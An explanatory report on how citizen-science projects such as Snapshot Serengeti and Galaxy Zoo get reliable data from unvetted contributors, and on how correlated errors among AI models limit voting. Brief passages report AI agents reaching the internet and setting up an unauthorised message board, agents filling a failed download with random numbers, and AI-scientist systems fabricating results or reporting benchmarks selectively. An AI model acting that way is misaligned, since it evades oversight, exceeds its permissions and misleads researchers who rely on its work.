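# Keeping research rigorous when most contributors are unvetted people or AI agents

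## How did citizen science come to trust data from strangers, and what do AI agents change?

Citizen science is research in which members of the public, mostly unpaid and mostly unknown to the scientists who use the results, collect or analyse data. The practice is older than the term, and *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) lists the US Cooperative Weather Service, begun in 1890, and the Christmas Bird Count, begun in 1900, among its longest-running projects. The largest platform for analysing data this way is now Zooniverse, a website with hundreds of projects and nearly 3 million volunteers, according to *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026).

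Citizen science projects had to work out how to get reliable results from unvetted people. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and take many steps on their own to complete a task. In this report, a contributor is any person or AI agent that submits work to a project, whatever their skill or motive.

### One photograph, from camera to dataset

Snapshot Serengeti, a Zooniverse project, placed 225 automatic cameras across 1,125 square kilometres of Serengeti National Park in Tanzania. Heat and movement trigger a camera, which takes up to three photographs in about a second. Researchers collect the memory cards every six to eight weeks, add the date, time and place to each set of pictures, and put the sets online. *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species* (Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues, 2015) includes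 the volunteers' individual votes on a few sets, so readers can follow one set from start to finish.

Image set ASG0000009 shows a spotted hyena. Fourteen volunteers classified it using a list of 48 species and species groups. Ten chose spotted hyena, two warthog, one jackal and one wildcat. They had no "I don't know" button, because people had overused it in a prototype. The project retires a picture when ten viewers give the same answer. It also retires a picture if the first five viewers all answer "nothing here", if ten viewers in total do, or if 25 viewers have named an animal without agreeing on which.

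The project then applied a plurality rule, which counts each vote equally and takes the answer with the most votes. The published record gives the species, the number of votes for it and a measure of disagreement called Pielou's evenness index. If p is the share of votes for each species and S is the number of species that volunteers named, the index is −Σ p ln p / ln S. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes are spread evenly. For the hyena, it is about 0.65.

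As a test, five researchers with long experience of identifying wildlife classified 4,149 randomly chosen sets, and the volunteers' combined answers matched theirs 96.6% of the time. The index averaged 0.45 where the volunteers were right and 0.73 where they were wrong. The hyena votes therefore looked more like a typical mistake than a typical success, yet the answer was correct. High disagreement is a good reason to send a picture to an expert rather than throw it away. In another, much harder set, five of the 25 viewers chose impala, five Grant's gazelle and five dik-dik, with the rest scattered. The algorithm correctly returned impala, but with those votes it could easily have returned another answer.

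The scientists never needed to know who the volunteers were. More than 28,000 registered and about 40,000 unregistered users supplied 10.8 million classifications.

### Four families of checks

For a long time, this kind of work did not persuade many scientists. Kosmala and colleagues describe researchers who found it hard to publish volunteer data, and others who mentioned it only in supplementary material. Kosmala and colleagues reply, in part, that professionals make mistakes too. Experienced observers flying over Alaska under ideal conditions recorded only 68% of the moose known to be there. Volunteer data should be compared with what professionals actually achieve, and a dataset should be judged by the checks behind it.

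Those checks are of four kinds. Redundancy means giving the same task to several contributors and comparing their answers, as with the hyena. In expert checks, a qualified person reviews all the submitted work, a sample of it (a spot check) or only the unusual records. Project FeederWatch, which counts birds at garden feeders, flags unlikely species and unusually large numbers, and over three years only 1.3% of its observations needed expert review. Experts can also prepare gold items, which are tasks with known correct answers, and mix them in with the other tasks to test contributors.

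Projects can use a contributor's track record to decide how far to trust their next piece of work. On the nature site iSpot, for example, people build a separate reputation for each group of species as other participants confirm their identifications. Projects can also use statistical aggregation, which combines many answers with a formula that can give more weight to contributors with lower estimated error rates.

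Projects use these families very unevenly. *The Verification of Ecological Citizen Science Data* (Baker, Drury and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 259 ecological schemes and found information on verification for only 142. Of those, 118 relied on experts, 24 on consensus among participants and 14 on automated methods, with some schemes using more than one. Only 13 schemes used information about the recorder's expertise, though this is probably an undercount, since an expert who has read someone's records for years will take that person's skill into account without any written rule. More recently, *The role of citizen science in mosquito-borne disease surveillance and control* found a similar pattern, with 33 of 61 studies using expert-led validation and three using full automation.

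Wiggins, Newman and colleagues surveyed project leaders about how they validate data for *Mechanisms for Data Quality and Validation in Citizen Science*. Of the 60 who answered, 77% used expert review, 23% had several participants repeat or rate the same item, and 3% (two projects) used control items with known answers. From the survey and their own experience, they drew up a framework of 18 mechanisms, sorted by when they act (before, during or after participation) and by whether the error comes from the protocol or the participant.

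Wiggins and colleagues note that where volunteers process existing images or text, the vast majority of projects use redundancy, with several people handling each item. Nearly all the projects in that survey instead collected observations in the field, where redundancy is harder because a bird may fly away before anyone else sees it. Expert review also depends on staff time, which most projects lack: the median project in the survey had one full-time member of staff.

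Large projects now combine all four families, with machine learning as the first step. *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of Euclid space telescope images for gravitational lenses, which are galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them. Neural networks scored 68 million objects. Volunteers then made more than 4.5 million classifications of the 300,000 highest-scoring objects, and the project weighted each volunteer's answers by that person's record on training images. Professional researchers graded just over 30,000 objects, and the search ended with 15,000 high-grade candidates. The researchers disagreed enough that the team also had to correct for the biases of individual graders.

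Smaller projects have moved the same way. In *Multi‐Species Impacts of Invasive Opuntia Cacti on Mammal Habitat Use*, a camera-trap study in Kenya, software first picked out the pictures likely to contain animals. At least 12 volunteers then looked at each of these pictures, and a species counted as present if 66% of them reported it. An expert's answer overrode the volunteers' vote.

### Four kinds of contributor

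How well any of these checks works depends on the pattern of contributors' errors. Four patterns matter:

- A careful and independent contributor tries to give the right answer, and its occasional errors say nothing about anyone else's. The technical name for this is conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one contributor's error carries no information about another's.
- A careful but correlated contributor tries just as hard, but goes wrong on the same items as the others more often than chance would produce.
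- A careless contributor makes frequent and haphazard errors, through inattention or lack of skill. A keen beginner who cannot yet tell antelopes apart belongs here too, since the effect on the data is the same.
- A strategic contributor acts to gain a reward, a rank or an outcome, and gives its best answer only when that happens to serve the purpose.

Volunteers have mostly been of the first and third kinds. According to *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, people on Zooniverse are motivated mainly by a wish to contribute to science, and Snapshot Serengeti gave its volunteers no formal training or testing. The volunteers therefore mean well but vary widely in skill, and they have no financial reason to misidentify an animal. They also differ in eyesight, screens and experience of animals, so they tend to make mistakes on different images,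 and a vote removes many of those mistakes.

This was never perfectly true. One of the most common errors in the combined Serengeti answers was calling a Grant's gazelle a Thomson's gazelle, a mistake many people make because the animals look alike. Wiggins and colleagues already listed "gaming the system" among the errors projects should prevent, and Fortson and colleagues now count data poisoning, the deliberate submission of false data, among the growing risks to citizen science platforms. Paid crowd work has a plainer incentive problem, because workers can give the task to a chatbot and keep the fee. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers on the future of collecting data from people.

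Copies of one AI model are much less independent of one another than human volunteers are. A project that shows an image to ten volunteers gets judgments from ten different people. If it shows the image to ten copies of one model, it uses the same trained network ten times, with small differences from the prompt and from randomness in how the model generates text. All ten copies share whatever errors the network learned, so they can agree unanimously on a wrong answer even when no one is trying to corrupt the data.

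Mixing models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. When models missed a question about Colombian law, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Using more accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated.

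Agents can also confer with each other, but most voting schemes assume that contributors don't. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had got onto the internet and turned an outside service into an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026).

Carelessness also looks different in an agent. When a tired volunteer misidentifies an antelope, other volunteers' votes correct the error. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on preparing earth-science data for agents, describes agents that responded to a failed download by filling in the missing variables with random numbers. The output has the form of a real dataset. The paper also cites audits of autonomous "AI scientist" systems that found fabrication, a high rate of coding failures, and selective reporting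 of the benchmarks on which a system's method looked good. A contributor might select benchmarks this way strategically or through carelessness, and the finished paper seldom shows which. An agent may also behave strategically without its operator wanting it to, if its training rewarded a score that was only a proxy for good work.

It is hard to say how much undisclosed AI use there already is in volunteer projects. Nearly a third of Zooniverse projects openly use machine learning, for instance to remove empty pictures or to learn from volunteers' answers. In September 2026 the platform published rules for using AI, after a year of workshops and four surveys sent to its whole mailing list. *A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) reports between 635 and just over 1,400 responses per survey. In the largest survey, respondents' main worry about AI was its effect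 on data quality, and very few said they had used AI to complete tasks.

That is mildly reassuring. But the respondents chose to answer and were reporting on their own behavior, and most of them thought the conduct in question was never appropriate or appropriate only for very specific tasks. Burgess and Blickhan say that the surveys served to frame discussion and were not a research study. The surveys also date from 2025, before much of the recent progress in agents.

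Zooniverse's *AI Ethics Framework* is mainly about the AI that project teams use. Teams must disclose where and why they use it, explain how they check its effect on data quality, and let volunteers choose whether to take part. According to a short answer in the FAQ, volunteers should not use tools such as ChatGPT or Gemini to classify unless a project has explicitly allowed it, because researchers come to the platform for human input. The framework doesn't describe a way to detect violations, so compliance depends on the same goodwill that has kept strategic volunteers rare.

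### Three kinds of work

A project can tolerate bad contributors if their work is easy enough to check. Some kinds of work are far harder to check than others.

The only way to check a label such as "spotted hyena" is for someone else to look at the picture, which takes about as much effort as the first look. Redundancy suits this work because each look takes only a few seconds. But the second look is only as good as the person or model doing it, and it adds nothing if both labelers share a blind spot.

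A program can check some results. Finding the factors of a very large number may take months of computing, but multiplying them together to confirm the answer takes an instant. A computer can also check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. A program that decides whether a submitted result is valid is called a verifier. If the verifier is sound, it hardly matters which of the four kinds of contributor submitted the result. Gusev and Bernal Neira add that the program can confirm that a formal statement follows, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims.

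Open-ended research, such as a new analysis or a whole paper, takes the most work to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of coding agents a topic or a field but no scientific ideas, and within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers distinguish three levels of trust in a result, based on a mechanical check, the judgment of other agents, or the judgment of people. A mechanical check is the strongest where it applies. Review by other agents takes little effort and can be repeated, but a reviewing agent can share the blind spots of the agent that did the work. The researchers could not finish the human review, and they estimate that a full one would take them months.

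Most papers need more than one of these. A program can rerun the calculations, but somebody still has to judge whether the data were a fair choice and whether the conclusion follows from them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that an agent makes thousands of decisions with no person involved, and that existing methods of verifying experiments do not allow for this. A reviewer who receives only the finished paper is unlikely to notice if one of those decisions was to replace a failed download with random numbers.

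## How much does asking several contributors help?

If contributors are equally skilled, answer independently and are right more often than not, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. We can calculate the gain using mathematics that dates back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that voters' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

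The theorem also requires people to vote for the answer they believe is right. They may vote otherwise even when they all want the right verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who thinks the defendant is guilty. She reasons that her vote matters only if the other eight split evenly, in which case four competent people think the defendant is innocent, so she should vote to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit someone they all believe is guilty.

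With n voters, the probability that exactly k of them are right is C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. The majority's accuracy is the sum of these probabilities for every k above n/2. Take three voters who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The same sum gives the other entries here:

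| Accuracy of one vote | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

Each extra pair of voters changes the group's accuracy less than the pair before. Two new voters can change the result only if the existing votes are one apart and both side with the minority, and such close votes become rarer as the group grows. These reversals fix more wrong majorities than they create if each voter is right more than half the time, but create more than they fix if each is right less than half the time. Nine voters who are each right 40% of the time therefore reach the correct answer only 27% of the time.

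Many tasks offer more than two answers, which lowers the accuracy each contributor needs. Under plurality voting, contributors only have to be more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Volunteers choosing from a list of 48 animals can be right 40% of the time and still produce a reliable vote if their mistakes are spread across many animals. But if most of them mistake one gazelle for another, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

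Adding votes can also lower accuracy when contributors differ in skill. Suppose an expert who is right 95% of the time votes with two beginners who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right only 82% of the time, so the project would do better to ask the expert alone. Real volunteers also vary in skill. Kosmala and colleagues report that newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti averaged 78.5% accuracy, while most people who had classified hundreds of images scored above 90%. Such differences are a reason to weight votes by skill.

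### What voting achieved in Snapshot Serengeti

*A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* reports the fullest test of the Serengeti votes. It compared the volunteers' winning answer with an expert answer on 3,829 pictures, using only pictures in which volunteers typically reported a single species. Each picture had about 27 votes. The two answers agreed on 97.9% of the pictures, and more than a third of the disagreements were on 29 pictures that the experts declared impossible to identify. Individual experts matched the final expert answers on 96.6% of pictures, slightly below the volunteers' combined vote.

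These figures probably overstate both groups' accuracy a little. Two senior researchers decided the answer when an expert disagreed with the volunteers or marked a picture as difficult. If an expert and the volunteers confidently made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it, and it counted as a correct answer.

To find out how many votes a picture needs, the researchers drew small random groups from the votes already cast and checked how often the answer with the most votes was right. A single volunteer was right about 85% of the time. Five votes gave about 90%, ten gave 95%, and after 20 votes accuracy leveled off near 98%.

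That is a large improvement, but it is well short of what the theorem predicts. Five independent voters who are each right 85% of the time should reach at least 97%, and nine should reach 99%. With 48 animals to choose from, they should do even better, because the wrong votes can be split among several animals.

Differences in difficulty between pictures could explain much of the gap. For example, if volunteers answering a yes-or-no question are right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the pictures and 45% of the time on the rest, their average accuracy is 85%. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy to almost 100% on the easy pictures but lowers it to 41% on the hard ones, so overall accuracy rises only to 88%. Adding more votes lowers accuracy on the hard pictures further.

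Volunteers who never communicate can still make errors together if they look at the same blurred photograph, which in statistical terms is a common cause of their errors. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated" and prove a replacement for Condorcet's theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still more accurate than small groups. It assumes the shared evidence helps voters more often than it misleads them. A very large group's accuracy then approaches the share of cases in which the evidence favors the right answer, plus half the share in which it favors neither answer. On this reading, the plateau near 98% is roughly the share of Serengeti pictures for which the correct species was the most popular answer. Researchers can also express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of votes, which is the number of independent votes that would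 carry the same information.

Accuracy varied widely between species. The combined answer was right for all 87 giraffes and all 28 hippopotamuses, but for only 70% of jackals and 50% of aardwolves. Volunteers often overlooked jackals, aardwolves and topi, and adding votes improved accuracy for these species up to about ten votes. For civets, genets and striped hyenas, the problem was false reports, and accuracy stayed low even with 30 votes.

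Rarity explains part of this. Swanson and colleagues list 27 genet records among about 322,000 image sets with animals. If the vote mislabeled just one in 10,000 of the other sets as genets, it would create 32 false records, more than the 27 listed. Volunteers also get little practice with rare animals, and many share a bias from being especially eager to report them.

A good result in one project also doesn't guarantee a good result in another. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* compared three camera-trap projects that used the same kind of plurality vote. The vote was 97.9% accurate in Snapshot Serengeti, 93.5% in AmazonCam Tambopata, and lower still in Wildwatch Kenya.

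### When to stop asking, and what to recheck

Under its retirement rules, Snapshot Serengeti stops collecting votes on a picture early when viewers agree, which leaves more votes for hard pictures. This saved the most votes on empty pictures, which made up almost three quarters of the 1.2 million image sets because waving grass and heat had triggered the cameras. Showing every empty set to 25 people would have taken about 22 million views, twice the number of classifications the project received, and stopping early avoided most of them.

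This shortcut could leave barely visible animals out of the data, because unsure volunteers sometimes chose "nothing here" instead of guessing. The 97.9% does not include these misses, since the experts checked only sets that the volunteers said contained animals.

Galaxy Zoo 2, a Zooniverse project on the shapes of galaxies, spread its votes more evenly. In *Galaxy Zoo 2*, Willett, Lintott and colleagues (2013) report that the site picked images at random for most of its 14 months, then showed those with few votes more often towards the end. The main sample finished with a median of 44 votes per galaxy and a minimum of 16. An even spread takes more effort, but it suits astronomers who want to use the vote shares as data.

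The volunteers' answer for a Serengeti picture was correct 99.8% of the time when the picture scored below 0.5 on the evenness index, where 0 means full agreement. It was correct 85% of the time above 0.5 and 71% of the time above 0.75. An expert who rechecks the high-scoring pictures will therefore mostly confirm the volunteers' answers.

The index is also useful after only five votes. At that point, a score below 0.5 is possible only if everyone who named an animal named the same one, and such answers were right at least 97% of the time. A project could stop collecting votes on those pictures and send the rest to more people. For a study of a rare species, the researchers recommend that an expert inspect every doubtful picture labelled as that species or as one that looks like it. The similar species matter because a jackal recorded as a more common species won't appear in a search for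 jackals.

### Galaxy Zoo and the mistakes volunteers share

The original Galaxy Zoo, which opened in 2007, asked the public to sort almost 900,000 galaxies, mainly into spirals and smooth ellipticals. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, report more than 40 million classifications by about 100,000 people, or around 38 per galaxy. The team counted only each person's first vote on a galaxy, so that no one could decide a result by voting repeatedly. It also discarded everything from 36 users who had classified the same few galaxies over and over, possibly with a script.

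In most comparisons with three professional catalogues, the volunteers' classifications matched more than 90% of the time. In the largest comparison, the volunteers reached 80% agreement on 10,868 of the galaxies that professionals had classed as elliptical, and they called all but ten of these elliptical. However, these comparisons leave out galaxies on which the volunteers were divided. They reached 80% agreement on only 19,649 of the 48,023 galaxies in that catalogue.

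The volunteers also called 1,676 galaxies elliptical that the professionals had not. Lintott and colleagues attribute this largely to the instructions, which never mentioned disks, whereas astronomers hesitate to call a galaxy with a clear disk elliptical. The volunteers had all read the same instructions, so asking more of them would not have helped.

To test for other shared habits, the team mixed mirror-image and black-and-white versions of some galaxies into the normal stream. Mirroring reverses the direction in which a spiral appears to turn, so unbiased volunteers would have swapped their clockwise and anticlockwise votes. Instead, the volunteers favoured anticlockwise in both versions. Removing colour had a smaller effect, raising the elliptical share of the vote from 55% to 56%. The volunteers became more cautious once the test began, so the team compared votes on the black-and-white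 images with votes on mirrored ones from the same period, rather than with earlier votes.

Distance caused a larger problem. The arms of a faint or faraway spiral may not show in the image, and volunteers then agree strongly that it is an elliptical. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010), in *Galaxy Zoo 1*, stress that this bias comes from the limits of the images and not from the use of volunteers. They estimated how many galaxies it misclassified under different voting rules. Taking the more popular of the two types classified every galaxy but got 19% wrong. Requiring 80% agreement cut the errors to 3% but left 60% of the galaxies unclassified. Requiring 95% agreement eliminated the errors but left 88% unclassified.

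The team corrected the votes instead of discarding so much. It grouped galaxies by true brightness, physical size and distance. For each combination of brightness and size, it took the nearest group with at least 30 galaxies and treated its ratio of ellipticals to spirals as the true one. If a more distant group's ratio was higher by some factor, the team divided the elliptical-to-spiral vote ratio of every galaxy in that group by that factor. One galaxy had 18 votes, 61% for elliptical and 39% for spiral, a ratio of about 1.6. Dividing this by about six gave 20% elliptical and 80% spiral, and the catalogue lists the galaxy as a spiral.

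The method assumes that the mix of galaxies of a given size and brightness does not change over the distances surveyed. It needs a measured distance for each galaxy, and it is more reliable for large samples than for any single galaxy. It also treats the votes on nearby galaxies as correct, so it can't remove a bias that affects those votes too.

Some errors survived. *Galaxy Morphological Classification Catalogue of the Dark Energy Survey Year 3 data* (2021) reports that a number of the corrected labels still looked questionable when compared with a neural network's predictions. *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), a catalogue of Hubble Space Telescope images, corrects for distance only on the first question, whether the galaxy is smooth or has features. For bars and spiral arms it gives uncorrected vote shares, so two galaxies of identical shape can receive very different shares if one is farther away.

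## What happens when contributors make the same mistakes?

Voting removes the errors that contributors make separately, but not the ones they share. In Galaxy Zoo, it could not correct a habit that volunteers got from their common instructions. AI models share many more of their errors than the volunteers did, and a panel of nine or even 32 different models can provide about as much information as two independent voters.

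### The effective number of votes

To work out how much correlated votes are worth, score each contributor 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If a contributor is wrong with probability p, this score has variance p(1 − p), or v for short. Now take k equally accurate contributors and look at the share of them who are wrong. If r is the mean correlation between two contributors' errors, the variance of that share is v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The term (k − 1)r appears because each contributor's errors overlap with those of k − 1 others. For m independent contributors, the variance would be v/m. The two variances are equal when

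m = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This m is the effective number of votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965. As k grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it:

| Mean correlation between errors | 3 votes | 9 votes | 1,000 votes | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 1,000 | none |
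| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Accuracy can keep rising even when the effective number of votes has a low ceiling. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared causes add noise but never make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote among enough voters still finds the truth. Accuracy stops rising when, on some items, most contributors are wrong for the same reason.

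### A blind spot that votes can't remove

Suppose several AI agents answer the same yes-or-no questions. They all get the same 10% wrong, and each independently has a 78% chance of answering any other question correctly. Each agent then answers about 70% of all the questions correctly (0.9 × 0.78).

A majority of nine agents is right on 97% of the items outside the blind spot and 87% of all items. Nine fully independent voters with the same individual accuracy would reach 90%. The gap widens as voters are added. With 25 voters, independent ones would reach 98%, while these agents would stay just under 90%, and more votes would never raise them above that limit.

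The correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.26 here, so the effective number of independent votes among nine agents is 2.9. A majority of three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time would be right 78% of the time, but these agents reach 87%. The effective number therefore measures duplicated information and is a poor guide to how accurate a majority will be.

In this example, unanimity is almost no evidence that an answer is right. All nine agents give the right answer on about 9.6% of items and the wrong one on 10%, so when they all agree, they are wrong slightly more than half the time. Among independent voters of the same accuracy, a unanimous answer would be wrong about once in 2,000 cases. Snapshot Serengeti could treat agreement as a sign that a picture was easy. A project that applied the same rule to these agents would accept their wrong answers on that 10%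 of items without further review.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows that any method that picks one of a panel's answers will be wrong on every question that all the members get wrong. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17 (5.2%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

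Chen also proves that this ceiling can't be calculated from correlations between pairs of models, because two panels can have identical accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often all their models fail together. A standard statistical model fitted to the measured correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the real figure. A project therefore has to measure joint failure directly, on questions with known answers.

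The format of a question also affects how often models fail together. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found no joint failures when the models chose from a list of options. When they had to write their own answers to 79 of these questions, all of them failed on the same ten. At least one model in a large panel is likely to guess the right option from a list, but research questions seldom come with one.

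### Nine models, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured the effective number for nine models from seven families, each from a different developer. In two of the three main datasets, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, it picks the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and their majority answer served as the answer key.

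| | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Explanations (AlphaNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between errors | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes from nine models | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
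| Effective votes from ten human labels | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The real vote fell 8 to 22 points short of the predictions from simulated panels, in which each model kept its own pattern of errors but erred independently of the others.

On the first dataset, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of their unanimous answers would have been wrong. The panel was wrong more often when the models disagreed, on 37% of those items. A project that sends split votes to an expert would therefore catch most of the errors but miss every unanimous one.

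Kohli then tried to recover the lost accuracy by combining the votes in other ways. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates each contributor's error rates without an answer key, closed 10.5% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy on the explanations, but did worse than a plain majority vote on the first dataset. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points, even though it used the answer key. A third method, which gives less weight to models whose errors overlap, closed 21% of the gap on one additional dataset but did worse than the plain majority on another. No method consistently closed more than 11% of the gap.

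Kohli calculated the human figures by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the hundred available, rather than following ten actual people through the items. This treats the annotators as interchangeable and erases any habit that one person carries from item to item, so the result describes an average crowd and not any particular group of ten. The answer key also came from the same hundred people, and on ambiguous items a model's "error" may be a reasonable reading. Ambiguity does not fully explain the models' shared errors, though, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes.

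All nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models are more accurate but no more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two chatbot responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have.

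Larger panels do not help much either. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on Kohli's three tasks and got 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. A panel with so few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had about 2.6 effective votes and outperformed every one of its members.

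### The same wrong answer

A plurality vote can survive many errors when the wrong votes split among several answers, but those of AI models often don't.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models make the same mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though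 the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also tested how such shared mistakes affect a vote. The researchers gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%.

Most of the accuracy lost in the vote comes from models making errors on the same questions, rather than from weak models. The least accurate model scored only 58%, but the 15 models averaged about 75%, and a vote among 15 independent models at that level would reach about 98%. One advantage of voting is that it doesn't require an answer key, which a project would need to find out which model is best.

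### Does a more diverse panel help?

Choosing models that differ more helps somewhat, provided the project doesn't give up accuracy to get the difference.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write. They collected the models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of them, since two texts with a similar structure take up less space compressed together than separately. They then repeated the procedure with the characters shuffled and subtracted the value predicted from the shuffled texts, to remove the effects of length and character frequency.

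They then scored all 501,942 possible five-model panels and took the 200 most diverse. On ten benchmarks unrelated to the original prompts, these panels gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels with equally accurate members. Diversity therefore removed about one wrong majority answer in ten. Right majority answers rose by less, from 71.6 to 72.4 per 100, because the diverse panels sometimes reached no majority where they would otherwise have reached a wrong one.

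Tieman and Markou call the underlying association modest and suggest this is partly because the models differed little, even though they came from 20 providers. They tested questions with fixed answers and leave agents that use tools or talk to one another to future work.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) audits several diversity measures, including the share of questions that two models do not both answer correctly. Across three benchmarks, that measure's correlation with the members' average error rate was between 0.97 and 0.99, so anyone who used it to pick a diverse panel would mostly be picking models with high error rates.

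Kim also tried every possible trio of models on each benchmark. The majority vote beat the trio's best member in 10% of trios on a test of knowledge and reasoning, 5% on a test of common misconceptions and 0.6% on questions that draw on several documents. In every trio, at least one of the other two models correctly answered a question that the best member got wrong. But the two weaker models outvoted a correct best member about three to four times as often as they corrected a wrong one. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the best member and the other half to compare it with the vote, the vote did somewhat better, winning in 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

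These results are consistent because the studies made different comparisons. Tieman and Markou compared diverse panels with other panels of equal ability, which avoids the problem that Kim describes. Kim compared panels with their best member, which is much harder to beat. A project should first check whether it needs a panel. If it does, it should choose the more diverse of two panels whose models are equally good.

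Making models more accurate can reduce shared mistakes more than making their errors less correlated. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, the chance that both accept it is p² + r × p(1 − p). If p = 25% and r = 0.36, this chance is 13.0%. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces it to 11.1%, while lowering p to 20% and keeping r at 0.36 reduces it to 9.8%.

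Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found almost exactly this drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same one. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a different type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

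However, replacing some of the most accurate models in a panel may make the panel more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two. The new panels were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate, and a separate measure of their diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The removed models ranked among the top six, and the replacements helped because those models largely repeated one another.

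### Where shared errors come from

A project can remove some causes of shared error and not others, so it helps to know which are at work.

Running the same model several times adds almost nothing. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks and estimated how strongly the models' underlying judgments were correlated. The correlation had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84 between repeated runs of one model, and was about 0.6 between models from different families. These estimates are usually higher than the correlation in whether answers are right or wrong, which is the one used in the formula for effective votes.

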